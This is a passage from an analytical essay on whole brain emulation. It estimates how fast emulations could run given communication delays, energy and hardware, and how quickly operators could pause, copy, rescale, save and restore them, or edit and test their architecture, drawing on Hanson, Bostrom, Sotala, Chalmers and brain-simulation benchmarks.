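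CerebroSim's delays range from 1 to 354 steps and average 75.7. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare time to send later ones early. It delivers spikes mainly to the processes that need them, whereas the standard method makes every process sort through many irrelevant ones. Together, these two changes improved performance by 59% to 262%.

If CerebroSim's steps are 0.1 milliseconds long, its average delay is about 7.6 milliseconds, enough for one hop at a speed-up of 7,000. The one-step delays would still limit the speed-up unless the neurons concerned shared a processor. Short delays occur mostly in short fibres, so an emulation's builders could give each processor a compact block of the brain. Spikes with short delays would still pass between neighbouring blocks, so the processors holding those blocks would need very fast links.

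The table gives the cap for several message times and delays.

| Time for a message to arrive | Cap if the shortest delay is 0.1 ms | 1 ms | 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 microseconds (three hops on LineShine) | 31 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 1.07 microseconds (one hop) | 93 | 930 | 9,300 |
| 0.5 microseconds (a signal crossing 100 metres without any switches) | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 nanoseconds (a signal crossing 10 centimetres) | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |

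Chace's figure of two million is the middle entry in the last row. A signal could travel more than 200 metres in 1.07 microseconds, so handling the message in the network equipment probably takes up much of the time for a hop. Better equipment could reduce that part without breaking any physical limit.

Longer delays give messages more time to arrive, but the amount of data stays the same. If each process on LineShine broadcasts one average message per step, the 16 processes on a node cause about 108 megabytes of deliveries, which would occupy the node's network links for about 0.54 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that would limit the simulation to less than a fifth of human speed. Sending one copy to each node, instead of one to each process, could cut the traffic to as little as a sixteenth and raise the limit to about three times human speed. The calculation is rough, and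 the step length is a guess, but on this machine the volume of spikes could limit speed more than the delay of a hop does.

### Hardware that could raise the cap

The Graphcore chips set their record because each core has fast memory beside it, but that memory is small. If the patch fills four chips, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses (the lower estimate) would fill about 2.3 million. The emulation would then be delayed by spikes travelling between chips, and spreading the patch over eight chips already slowed it down. Schöfmann and colleagues say that even the next-largest benchmark models, with at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit into this kind of memory.

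Analogue circuits are another option. BrainScaleS-2 runs 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a spike with a delay of one millisecond has to arrive within one microsecond. One hop on LineShine takes slightly longer than that, although spikes with longer delays could arrive in time. The number of connections is a harder problem. Each neuron circuit on the chip has 256 synapses, while a neuron in the benchmark has 3,880 on average, so it would need the synapses of about 15 circuits.

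Making the machine smaller shortens every signal path. A signal could cross a cabinet one metre wide in 5 nanoseconds, which would allow a 200,000-fold speed-up for spikes with a delay of one millisecond. But all the heat would then come from a single cabinet.

### Energy and heat

Researchers compare brain simulations by the energy they use per synaptic event, which is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. Schöfmann and colleagues collected the table's figures for the cortical patch. The last column scales them up to a human brain with 170 trillion synapses and neurons that fire 3.2 times a second, as those in the patch do. Such a brain would have 5.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second.

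| Machine | Speed-up on the patch | Energy per event (nanojoules) | Power for a human-scale network at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 1.0 | 601 | 330 megawatts |
| One 128-core computer | 1.5 | 330 | 180 megawatts |
| Two 128-core computers | 1.9 | 480 | 260 megawatts |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 3.7 | 74 | 40 megawatts |
| neuroAIx | 20 | 48 | 26 megawatts |
| Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 13 | 7 megawatts |
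| Agilex 7, a chip with rewirable circuits | 1.3 | 9 to 21 | 5 to 11 megawatts |

The measurements aren't fully comparable. For instance, the neuroAIx figure includes external memory and other parts of its boards, while the Graphcore figure covers only the chips. Faster machines have mostly needed less energy per event, but the Agilex chip uses the least energy and is one of the slowest.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so even 7 megawatts is roughly 360,000 times as much. Running the Graphcore version at 1,000 times human speed would take 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. This estimate is optimistic, because spikes in a brain-sized machine would have to travel between many chips. On ordinary processors, simulating the patch used 45% more energy per event on two computers than on one.

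Making the machine smaller shortens signal delays but makes heat harder to remove. If engineers matched the brain's efficiency, an emulation would use 20 watts at human speed and proportionally more at higher speeds. Hanson's book, quoted on the excerpt page *reversible computing*, cites an estimate of 10 watts per cubic centimetre for a nanotechnology machine at maximum output. At that density, a machine with a brain's volume of about 1.3 litres could use 13 kilowatts, enough to run the emulation at 650 times human speed.

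A larger machine could use more power, but its signals would have further to travel. If signal speed allows a speed-up of two million for a brain-sized machine, the limits set by power and signal speed are equal when the machine is seven or eight times as long as a brain in each direction. The speed-up is then about 270,000. The hardware is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how much depends on Hanson's condition about cooling.

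Hanson concludes that an emulation could run at human speed on far less than 20 watts if it used reversible hardware, which avoids erasing bits. By Landauer's principle, the heat the brain gives off in the time a neuron takes to react is enough to erase more than a million bits per synapse, according to the passages in *reversible computing*. He doubts that a synapse does the equivalent of a million logical operations in that time, so most of this heat is probably unrelated to the logic of thought. No large computer uses reversible hardware yet.

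Reversible circuits use less energy when they run slowly. If the heat from an operation is inversely proportional to the time *t* that the circuit takes over it, then

cost of one operation = (hardware rent per second × *t*) + (*k* ÷ *t*),

where *k* depends on the circuit and the price of energy and cooling. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which fits Hanson's claim that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. To make an emulation think faster at the same cost per thought, its operators would have to add circuits and leave each one slow. Once it couldn't use any more circuits, they would have to run each one faster, and every thought would take more energy.

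### What extra speed costs

*Scales* defines the "top cheap" speed as the highest speed at which an emulation's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. Hanson expects cost to stay nearly proportional over a wide range of speeds because a brain does so much in parallel. In the book's *Introduction*, he gives this range as a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The fastest emulations would then run at least a trillion times faster than the slowest and cost at least a trillion times as much.

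This rule fails at the slow end because of the fixed cost of memory that AI Impacts describes. With memory at $10,000 an hour, even an emulation running at a millionth of human speed would cost at least that much, unless its operators could move most of its state to cheaper storage.

At the fast end, existing machines follow the rule over a much smaller range. If rent depends only on the number of nodes, the quarter-brain version of CerebroSim became 14 times faster while the cost of each second of model time rose by 11%. For the half-brain version, each second of model time cost 41% more on 18,432 nodes than on 2,304. The cortical patch on Graphcore chips can't go much above a speed of 22.7 without a large rise in cost, because doubling the number of chips nearly tripled the cost of each second of model time.

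These results don't rule out a top cheap speed of a million times human speed, since Hanson assumes hardware designed for emulations. But that speed is about 44,000 times that of the fastest digital simulation of one square millimetre of cortex. Hanson says the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are scarce, and the typical emulation in his book runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

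## How quickly could operators change the speed?

Operators could pause or slow an emulation almost at once. They could also speed it up at once if the machine had been running below its limit. To go beyond that limit they would have to add processors, improve the software or change the chips, which could take anything from minutes to years.

The times in the table are rough estimates for a human-sized emulation on digital hardware. The gains in the last three rows come from brain simulations.

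| Change | Likely time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, slow down or return to full speed | Under a second | Any speed up to the machine's present limit |
| Reload a saved state on the same machine | Seconds to hours | None, but returns the emulation to an earlier moment |
| Divide the model among more processors already owned | Minutes to hours | Raises the limit until communication delays dominate |
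| Improve the software | Weeks to years | 2 to 20 times faster in past cases |
| Buy newer processors | Months | About 7 times faster over five years of graphics cards |
| Design a new chip | Years | Perhaps 10 times or more |

### Pausing and slowing

A digital emulation advances one step at a time, so operators can pause it by not starting the next step. They can slow it down by making the program wait between steps. If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity and the machine computes it in 10 microseconds, the emulation runs at ten times human speed. Adding a 90-microsecond wait after every step slows it to human speed, and removing the wait restores the original speed.

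Analogue hardware doesn't allow this. According to *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), BrainScaleS, the analogue predecessor of the BrainScaleS-2 chip, runs 10,000 times faster than living neurons. Its circuits set the speed, as they do in BrainScaleS-2, so an operator can't lower it in software. Its capacitors are too small, and its currents too large, for the circuits to interact with the outside world in real time, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). The synapse circuits hold their state for only a few hundred microseconds, so an operator couldn't pause the network for longer than that and then resume it.

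### Saving and restoring a mind

Restoring an emulation exactly requires saving more than its voltages and synapse strengths. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a simulator that also saves the clock, the recovery period of neurons that have just fired, and the events still waiting for delivery. To replay a run exactly, it must also restore the state of its random-number generators.

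The undelivered spikes could take up a lot of space. Suppose a human-sized network has 170 trillion synapses, fires 3.2 times a second, runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and uses the delays in CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation on LineShine. It would have about 4 trillion deliveries pending at any moment, but these would come from at most 10 billion spikes, because each spike goes to thousands of synapses. CoreNEURON, a faster engine for the widely used NEURON simulator, therefore saves one record for each spike and works out the pending deliveries again when the simulation restarts (Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues, *CoreNEURON*, 2019).

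Researchers already need to save simulations and resume them later, because many supercomputers stop any job after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, while simulations of learning can run for a week to a month. Kumbhar and colleagues also let users restart one saved state several times with different inputs or random numbers. The same method would let an operator copy an emulation and give each copy different work.

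### Moving to more processors

If the operators already own spare processors, they can stop the program, save its state, divide it among the larger number of processors and restart. Most of the model may have to move. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes how the NEST simulator assigns neurons to processors in turn and stores each neuron's incoming synapses with it. Under this scheme, going from 1,000 processors to 2,000 would move half the neurons, and going from 1,000 to 1,100 would move about 91%.

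Some simulators, such as the one in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, can resume a run but can't divide the network differently. This simulator also collects the whole saved state on one coordinating computer, which would be unworkable for an emulated human brain that fills petabytes.

A better design lets every process write its own share. In *Distributed Compressed Sparse Row Format for Spiking Neural Network Simulation*, Wang (2023) stores the connections, the state of each neuron and synapse, and the spikes in transit in separate files for each part of the network. He suggests using the same files to divide the network again for a different machine. The files take up about 12 gigabytes for the cortical patch and 49 gigabytes for a network with four times as many synapses, or roughly 40 bytes per synapse in both cases. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses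 would take up about 7 petabytes. The files are plain text, so a more compact format would need much less space.

Existing simulations give some idea of how long it takes to set up a network:

- Schöfmann and colleagues need about 130 seconds to build the table that routes spikes through the cortical patch on four Graphcore chips, and another 4 seconds to compile the program. The setup therefore takes more than three times as long as one of their test runs. They can save the result and reload it later, but moving to a different number of chips would mean building the table again.
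- Golosio and colleagues cut the setup time for their macaque model from 686 seconds to 55.5 by building the network directly on the GPUs. They estimate that the whole of the Leonardo supercomputer could set up a random network of 35 trillion connections in about a minute and a half. That is about a fifth of the connections in a human brain, by the lower estimate.

Analogue chips also take time to set up. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) notes that a run on BrainScaleS-2 can be short compared with its setup, so users often prepare the chip once and then do several runs.

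### Loading a human connectome

A scanned brain would probably take longer to set up than a random network of the same size. In the macaque model, each GPU generates its own connections from random numbers. When a connection runs between two GPUs, both start their generators from the same seed, so they produce matching lists of neurons without exchanging messages. Golosio and colleagues report that sending those lists between computers adds considerably to the setup time of large networks. An emulation's processors would have to read the scanned wiring from storage and also exchange the lists, unless somebody had prepared them in advance. Golosio and colleagues' software can't yet load a complete connectome from a file efficiently.

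The shortest possible loading time is

loading time = size of the saved state ÷ total reading speed.

The table assumes 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and a saved state of 3 petabytes, the upper figure on the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The reading speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Where the saved state is | Assumed reading speed | Loading time |
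|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 100 gigabytes per second | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Faster shared storage | 1 terabyte per second | 50 minutes |
| A drive beside each chip | 5 gigabytes per second for each drive | 16 seconds |

The 16-second figure applies only if each drive already holds the right share of the brain. That would be true if the operators were returning to an earlier state on the same machine. If they were adding processors, much of the data would first have to cross the network. In either case, building the routing tables could add minutes. A more detailed model could also be far larger. At level 6 of the roadmap, loading 1,000 petabytes from the faster shared storage would take more than 11 days.

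The emulation wouldn't notice the wait, but its users would lose working time. If a restart takes *R* hours and raises the speed-up from *a* to *b*, the emulation makes up the lost thinking after

*a* × *R* ÷ (*b* − *a*) hours at the new speed.

Suppose the restart takes 50 minutes and doubles the speed. Fifty minutes after resuming, the emulation would reach the point it would have reached without the restart, so even a slow restart would usually be worthwhile if the operators had enough spare processors to increase the speed substantially.

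### Better software

Small software changes can be quick. Schöfmann and colleagues can recompile their program in seconds after changing the neuron model, and they chose some of its settings by trying many combinations. Larger gains usually require redesigning how a program stores and moves data.

The clearest example is SpiNNaker, which became 20 times faster on the cortical patch between 2018 and 2019 with the same type of chip. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, attribute the gain to software. The developers divided spike processing among more cores and synchronized the cores better. They also changed the neurons' starting voltages to avoid a burst of firing in the first step. However, the number of circuit boards also doubled, from 6 to 12. If that at most doubled the speed, the other changes made the simulation at least ten times faster in about a year.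 Separate software work made loading the network several orders of magnitude faster.

Kumbhar and colleagues reorganised how NEURON stores and processes its data, which made simulations 2 to 7 times faster and cut memory use by a factor of 4 to 7. This gain is smaller than the previous one, but the comparison is cleaner because the results were identical to the last bit before and after the change.

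Other reported gains come from both software and hardware. Kurth and colleagues used newer code and processors and report a tenfold improvement over earlier work, though in their table the fastest run is less than five times faster than the fastest run of 2018. Senk and colleagues say that the two contributions are hard to separate, partly because NEST versions only a few years old are difficult to run on recent computers.

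An emulation's operators would also have to check that faster software still ran the same mind. Simulation researchers usually compare statistics, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated. Senk and colleagues cite work on the cortical patch in which the correlations stayed the same even after researchers replaced individual synapse strengths with averages. A person's memories presumably depend on those individual strengths, so an emulation could lose its memories and still pass this test. Software that gives bit-for-bit identical results, as CoreNEURON does, avoids the problem. Software that gains speed by rounding numbers or leaving out details would need testing on the emulation itself, which could take longer than writing the software.

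### More chips and new chips

Operators without spare processors would have to rent or buy some. Renting could be quick if a suitable machine were free. Buying tens of thousands of chips would probably take months, because the operators would also need a building, power, cooling and a network to connect the chips. That estimate is a rule of thumb, and shortages could make the wait much longer.

Newer chips can increase the speed even if the number of chips stays the same. The GPU program GeNN ran the cortical patch nearly seven times faster on a 2023 system than on a 2018 one, although some of the gain came from updates to GeNN.

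Using chips with rewirable circuits is a compromise between writing new software and making a new chip. In results collected by Senk and colleagues, one cluster of such chips ran the patch at 4 times real time in 2022, and neuroAIx reached 20 times real time a year later. Both used chips from the same manufacturing generation, but neuroAIx had circuits designed for the task and a better communication network. However, Schöfmann and colleagues point out that changing the neuron model on this kind of hardware often requires regenerating the circuit design, which takes much longer than recompiling a program.

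Developing a completely new chip takes years. SpiNNaker's successor uses a much newer manufacturing process, and its designers expect it to be about ten times as dense and as energy-efficient as the original. In 2025, six years after the original reached real time on the cortical patch, Senk and colleagues still described those gains as expected, and their comparison included no result for the new chip. Even if AI shortened the design work, somebody would still have to manufacture, test and connect the chips.

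How soon the first emulation could run much faster depends mainly on how much spare hardware its builders already have. If they have a large reserve of suitable processors, they might raise its speed within a day, but if the emulation already uses their whole machine, a similar increase might take months or years.

### Speeding up the body and the world

If operators sped up only the brain, the emulation's body would seem to it to hardly move. Suppose the brain runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain, but its virtual body and room still run at human speed. Reaching for a cup takes half a second in the room, but the emulation would wait more than eight minutes for its hand to get there.

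The body and surroundings therefore have to run at the same speed as the brain. Schreiber and colleagues managed this for their virtual bee because its body and motion needed only four numbers: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. The processor that updated them ran at 100 million clock ticks per second, or 100,000 for each second of the bee's time. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, had already demonstrated three other tasks in which both the simulated agent and its environment ran several orders of magnitude faster than in nature.

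A person's surroundings would take far more computing. At a speed-up of 1,000, a virtual room that needs 60 new images for every second of the emulation's time would need 60,000 per wall-clock second, or one every 17 microseconds. The computer must also calculate sounds, touch and the movement of objects at the same pace. If the brain has to wait for any of these before its next step, the slowest one sets the speed of the whole emulation. The operators could reduce the work with a plainer room or simpler images.

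Operators can't speed up the real world. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a human, a web page that took half a second to load would keep it waiting for more than eight minutes of its own time. An experiment in a physical laboratory would still take the same amount of real time.

### Talking to people

At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-second pause in conversation lasts nearly 17 minutes for the emulation, and a ten-minute chat takes almost a week. Live speech would also be too low for the emulation to hear, because a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would reach it as one vibration every five seconds.

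The operators could avoid this by recording what the person says. Suppose they pause the emulation while somebody asks a five-second question, then run it at a speed-up of 1,000 and play it the recording at a matching rate. Playback takes five milliseconds of wall-clock time. The emulation can then think for ten subjective minutes in another 0.6 seconds, and a loudspeaker can deliver the answer at an ordinary pace. The person hears a carefully considered reply after a normal pause, and the emulation doesn't experience the long silences.

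This works for questions and answers, but less well for a conversation in which people interrupt each other or react to a facial expression halfway through a sentence. The operators would have to run the emulation at human speed for that. In a ten-minute conversation, it would lose almost a week of thinking at its usual speed. They could instead start a second copy to talk while the original kept working, if they had enough memory for both.

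### One fast mind or many copies

Running one mind at 1,000 times human speed takes as much computing power as running a thousand minds at human speed, but the two need different machines. A thousand copies of a 3-petabyte emulation need 3,000 petabytes of memory, the capacity of 37.5 million H100s. One fast emulation needs only 3 petabytes, and with an event-driven program its arithmetic would take between 4.5 million and 15 million H100s without using their matrix circuits. But message delays on present machines would probably rule out that speed. Each copy could run on its own group of chips and rarely communicate with the others, so existing hardware is better suited to running copies, provided there is enough of it.

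Copies would be cheap to make compared with the first emulation. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that one brain scan would be enough for any number of copies, and that improvements to the program's efficiency would benefit them all. He mainly asks whether running the same life many times would be as valuable as running many different lives. He imagines copies running in parallel on separate computers or one after another on the same computer. Because they receive identical inputs and random numbers, they all live exactly the same life.

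A thousand copies like that would be worth no more to an employer than one. The operators would have to give them different tasks or information, and their experiences would then diverge.

Suppose a job needs *W* hours of thought, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes *D* hours. One mind running at 1,000 times human speed finishes in *W* ÷ 1,000 hours. A thousand copies at human speed need at least *W* ÷ 1,000 hours or *D* hours, whichever is longer. If the job is 1,000 hours of work that splits into independent one-hour tasks, both could finish in an hour. If 100 of those hours have to happen in order, the copies need at least 100 hours, while the fast mind still needs one.

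The bee experiment shows the difference, because each of its 320 generations depended on the results of the one before. The flights would have taken almost 18 hours at life speed, even if all the bees in a generation had flown at once, compared with about half an hour for the whole experiment on one fast chip. Adding more bees to each generation wouldn't have shortened the 18 hours. Senk and colleagues want faster simulations for a similar reason, since a researcher often needs one simulation's result to decide what to try next.

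A fast mind could also do the work of many copies by doing their tasks one after another. The operators could restore the same saved state before each of a thousand one-hour tasks, so that each task began with a fresh mind. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking would take an hour in total, but if each reload took 16 seconds, reloading would add almost four and a half hours. A thousand separate copies would avoid that delay once they had started.

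Copies are more useful than a single fast mind when the outside world limits how quickly work can be done. A thousand copies could teach a thousand pupils or control a thousand human-sized robots at once. A single fast mind would have to switch constantly between them and keep track of every conversation. Copies would also suit work that divides easily, such as checking a large collection of documents, though they would tend to make the same mistakes because they started as the same person.

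In Hanson's society of emulations, speed depends on the job. Emulations that deal with humans run at human speed, those that control small robots run faster, and the typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Employers can choose freely among these speeds because he assumes that an hour of thought costs nearly the same at all of them. If the highest speeds cost much more per thought, as they do on present machines, employers would reserve them for urgent work that they couldn't divide among copies.

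## How quickly could operators change the architecture?

Operators could edit an emulated brain in seconds, but finding out whether the edit had improved its thinking would take much longer, because the emulation would have to run with the change for a while. On a fast machine, a small adjustment might take a few hours to test. A large one could take years, mainly because nobody knows what to change.

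Chace expects the builders of the first human-level machine to experiment with its architecture, and Bostrom expects such experiments to be far easier on an emulation than on a living brain. Bostrom's examples are adding neurons to one area of the cortex and making neurons more or less excitable. The editing itself would be easier because an operator can change any number in the model and reload the saved state if the result is bad, whereas a surgeon can't reach a thousand chosen neurons without disturbing others and can't undo the operation.

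### Five kinds of change

Changes to the architecture range from adjusting the strength of one chemical signal to redesigning the whole brain. The test lengths in the table are guesses, included only to show how much waiting times could vary.

| Change | Example | What operators must understand first | Model time for a useful test | Wall-clock time at a speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global setting | Strengthen the effect of dopamine everywhere by 5% | How the chemical acts in the model, and what range is safe | 1 week | 1.7 hours |
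| Local edit | Make one group of neurons less excitable | What those neurons do, and what depends on them | 30 days | 7.2 hours |
| Added neurons | Enlarge one area of the cortex | How new neurons should connect and learn | 1 year | 3.7 days |
| Replacement by faster code | Swap the cerebellum for a shorter program | Everything the part does for the rest of the brain | 30 days | 7.2 hours |
| Redesign | New learning rules or a new layout of areas | How the whole brain produces thought | 20 years, if the mind has to grow up | 73 days |

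Global settings are the easiest to change. An H100 can read its entire 80 gigabytes of memory in about 27 milliseconds, so a machine built from these chips could strengthen or weaken every synapse in an emulated brain in well under a second. People already make this kind of change when they drink coffee, and Sotala suggests that an upload could alter itself to mimic the effects of drugs. Pharmacology would give operators some idea of which settings to change and by how much. But they can only adjust dopamine in a model that includes it, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave out neuromodulators.

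Local edits require a map of what each group of neurons does, which a wiring diagram doesn't provide. An emulation would make this map easier to produce, because researchers could record every neuron at once and switch off any group. But one neuron may take part in many activities, so an edit that calmed a fear of dogs might also dull the emulation's reaction to other dangers.

A billion extra neurons with 2,000 synapses each would take up only about 35 terabytes, a little over 1% of a 3-petabyte model. But the scan wouldn't show how to wire them, because they never existed in the original brain. Operators could copy the wiring of nearby neurons, vary it slightly, and let the emulation learn to use the new neurons. The model would need realistic learning rules to do this, and neuroscientists can't yet supply them.

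Some evidence suggests that a larger brain would help. Sotala notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among people and across species. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation among people at about 0.4, so size accounts for roughly 16% of the variation in ability. But those larger brains developed with their extra tissue from the start, so they are weak evidence of what enlarging an adult brain would do.

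Replacing a part with faster code that did exactly the same job wouldn't make the emulation think better, but it could free a lot of computing power. As an example of how large such gains can be, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000, and better hardware about 1,000. But the people who wrote those algorithms could state precisely what counted as a correct answer, which nobody can do for most parts of the brain.

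The operators could at least test a replacement part without changing the mind. They would send the new code the same inputs as the original part, compare the two outputs for a month of model time, and connect the new code only if the outputs matched. The test would miss any situation that didn't arise during that month, such as a bereavement.

A redesign offers the largest potential gains but requires the most knowledge. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a new brain area that would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives a scene. Just as we see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, a mind with a codic cortex would immediately see that two differently written programs do the same thing. Nobody knows how to design such an area, and a team that did would be close to being able to design a mind without copying one.

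### How long a trial takes

The time needed to test one change is

wall-clock time per trial = edit and rebuild + (model time of the test ÷ speed-up).

The table applies this to a 30-day test and assumes each edit and rebuild takes an hour, which is within the range of restart times estimated earlier. The slowest speed in the table is the fastest that Fudan's Digital Brain has reached.

| Speed-up | Time for the test alone | Time with the edit and rebuild | Trials per year, one after another |
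|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 5.5 years | 5.5 years | 0.2 |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days and 1 hour | 12 |
| 100 | 7.2 hours | 8.2 hours | about 1,070 |
| 1,000 | 43 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes | about 5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 seconds | 1 hour | about 8,760 |

If the first emulation is slow, its operators can hardly experiment on it. At human speed, they are no faster than doctors running a month-long drug trial, although they can undo the treatment. Speeding up the emulation helps a great deal until it runs at about 720 times human speed. Beyond that, each rebuild takes longer than the test.

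Operators could also test many edits at once on separate copies. A hundred copies at human speed, each with a different edit, would give a hundred results after 30 days. One emulation at a speed-up of 100 would need 34 days to test the same edits one after another. But the copies lose their advantage if each round of edits depends on the results of the last. Ten such rounds would take about ten months at human speed, however many copies there were, and about three and a half days at a speed-up of 100.

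Sotala imagines a mind making thousands or millions of copies of itself to try out modifications, then deleting those whose changes were harmful or useless. Some changes could cause hidden long-term problems, so he suggests long, intensive tests to find them. Running that many copies would take a huge amount of hardware.

Testing many edits also produces false successes. If the operators test 1,000 edits that do nothing, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of looking like an improvement, about 50 will pass. Testing those 50 again on fresh tasks would leave two or three, and a third test would probably remove them. Each extra round takes 8.2 hours at a speed-up of 100, and running more copies doesn't shorten it.

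Small improvements are hard to detect for another reason. A mind does better on some days than on others, so the operators need many runs to tell an improvement from luck. A common rule of thumb in statistics is

runs needed for each version = 16 × (typical spread of scores ÷ size of the improvement)².

If scores typically vary by 5% from run to run, detecting an improvement of 1% takes 400 runs of the edited emulation and 400 of the original. Detecting an improvement of 0.1% takes 40,000 of each.

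Unlike patients in a medical trial, copies of an emulation can all start from the same saved state and face the same tasks, so differences between individuals can't obscure the result. The operators would still have to vary the circumstances from run to run, because they would learn nothing new from an exact repeat.

Better software could reduce the number of trials. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some newer simulation programs support automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect a chosen result. Operators could use it to find promising edits without testing every synapse separately. They would need a result that a program can score, such as the number of words the emulation remembers from a list. The method also has to store or recompute a record of the run, and a full record of an emulated brain takes petabytes per second of model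 time. Automatic differentiation would therefore suit changes that act within seconds better than changes that affect a person's judgement over several years.

### How alterable is a copied brain?

The arithmetic assumes that the operators have edits worth testing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, doubts that emulation by itself would supply any. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because its developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. He thinks emulation resembles reproduction in this respect, because once a copy is accurate enough, making it more accurate brings it closer to the original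 person without making it more intelligent.

Chalmers leaves open the possibility that emulations could lead to systems above the human level. People might modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works and then build something better by another method. Emulations on fast hardware could also speed up this research. Chalmers allows decades for the step from human-level AI to a system more intelligent than any human, which he considers a cautious estimate. He doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain wouldn't count as such a system on speed alone.

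Sotala is more hopeful about digital minds in general, but he too distinguishes emulations from designed AI. To modify itself, a mind has to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Designers can make an AI easy to understand, and it may even be able to read its own design documents. An upload would have no such documents, and Sotala expects it to have a harder time modifying itself, especially if uploading arrives before neuroscientists fully understand the brain. That order is likely, since emulation is meant to copy a brain without having to understand it.

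Hanson is the most pessimistic of these writers. According to the summary of his book on the archived *Age of Em* site, complex brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise emulations "beyond a limited set of tweaks". That set needn't be small, since the summary also mentions a later time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available. But he expects these to adjust a human mind, and his emulated workers remain recognisably human throughout the book.

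He explains why in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a blog post that compares brains with software. Programmers have plenty of empty memory, so they usually write new code for a new function and keep it fairly separate from the rest. Brain tissue is bulky and uses a lot of energy, so evolution had to fit new abilities into existing circuits. Over time this produced a system that is very well integrated but hard to take apart. Brains also don't separate memory from processing, or learning from doing, as computers can. Changing one part of a brain may therefore affect many others, while a programmer can often change one part of a system without affecting the rest.

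The same post points out that brains withstand local damage better than software does, perhaps because they have more redundancy. That would make local edits safer but also make many of them useless, because the rest of the brain would compensate.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) disagreed on a mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought that people could strip an emulation down to a generic human mind. Hanson compared the task to working out a general financial system from dozens of old financial programs, with only their machine code and not the readable version that the programmers wrote.

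Smigrodzki replied that brains are different because they organise themselves. In his view, a few principles, acting on generic tissue and a lifetime of experience, produce all the detail, so engineers would need to understand only those principles. He also thought that the brain is modular, citing devices that use signals from a few hundred electrodes in the brain to move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He argued, too, that by the time emulations exist, whole scientific disciplines will have spent decades describing the brain.

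Hanson answered that many ordinary programs also learn from data, and that old statistical software is no easier to untangle than old financial software. He said that nobody knows that the brain runs on a few principles without masses of supporting detail, and that building a brain from one kind of device doesn't show that it is more modular than most software.

The electrodes are weak evidence for Smigrodzki's conclusion. Engineers can bypass the path from brain to limb because they know what it is for and can see whether the limb moves. They know much less precisely what the areas involved in planning or judgement should produce. Hanson's comparison with old software also suggests that easy experiments might not make a brain easy to reorganise. Programmers can already copy, edit and rerun old software as often as they like, and they still find it very hard to reorganise. But this is only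 a comparison, and nobody has yet tried to reorganise an emulated brain of any size.

### Evidence from flies, crabs and mice

The closest work to such an attempt is by Shiu and colleagues, whose simplified 2024 model of the fruit fly brain responds to sugar signals much as real flies do. They silenced neurons in the model to find which ones feeding depended on, and directly activated others to see which would move the fly's feeding muscles. They then tested the model's predictions in real flies by switching on neurons with light, and the predictions were largely correct.

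This partly supports Chace and Bostrom. Researchers can find out which neurons in a brain-sized network matter for a behaviour much faster by editing a model, even a crude one, than by breeding flies for each experiment. But feeding is a quick response that doesn't require the model to learn anything. The edits also showed how to trigger or block a behaviour that the fly already had, which is much easier than giving it a better one. Shiu and colleagues could check their predictions against living flies, but operators who improved an emulated person beyond any human would have no living example to check against.

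There is another difficulty, even in a smaller circuit. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Each version combined synapse strengths and cell properties differently. Some versions with very different settings produced almost exactly the same rhythm.

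This is partly good news for an operator, because it suggests that a brain can tolerate a lot of variation in its settings. But it also means that a model can match recordings of a brain's activity and still have the wrong settings. Two models that behave alike before an edit may behave differently after it, so an emulation could pass every test of likeness to the original person and still respond to an edit in a way that the person's brain wouldn't. An edit that helped one emulated person might also harm another.

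The best evidence that a single change can improve a complex brain comes from mice. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, which helps synapses strengthen during learning. The mice, nicknamed "Doogie", did better than ordinary mice on several tests of learning and memory. In an emulation that modelled this receptor, the equivalent edit would take seconds.

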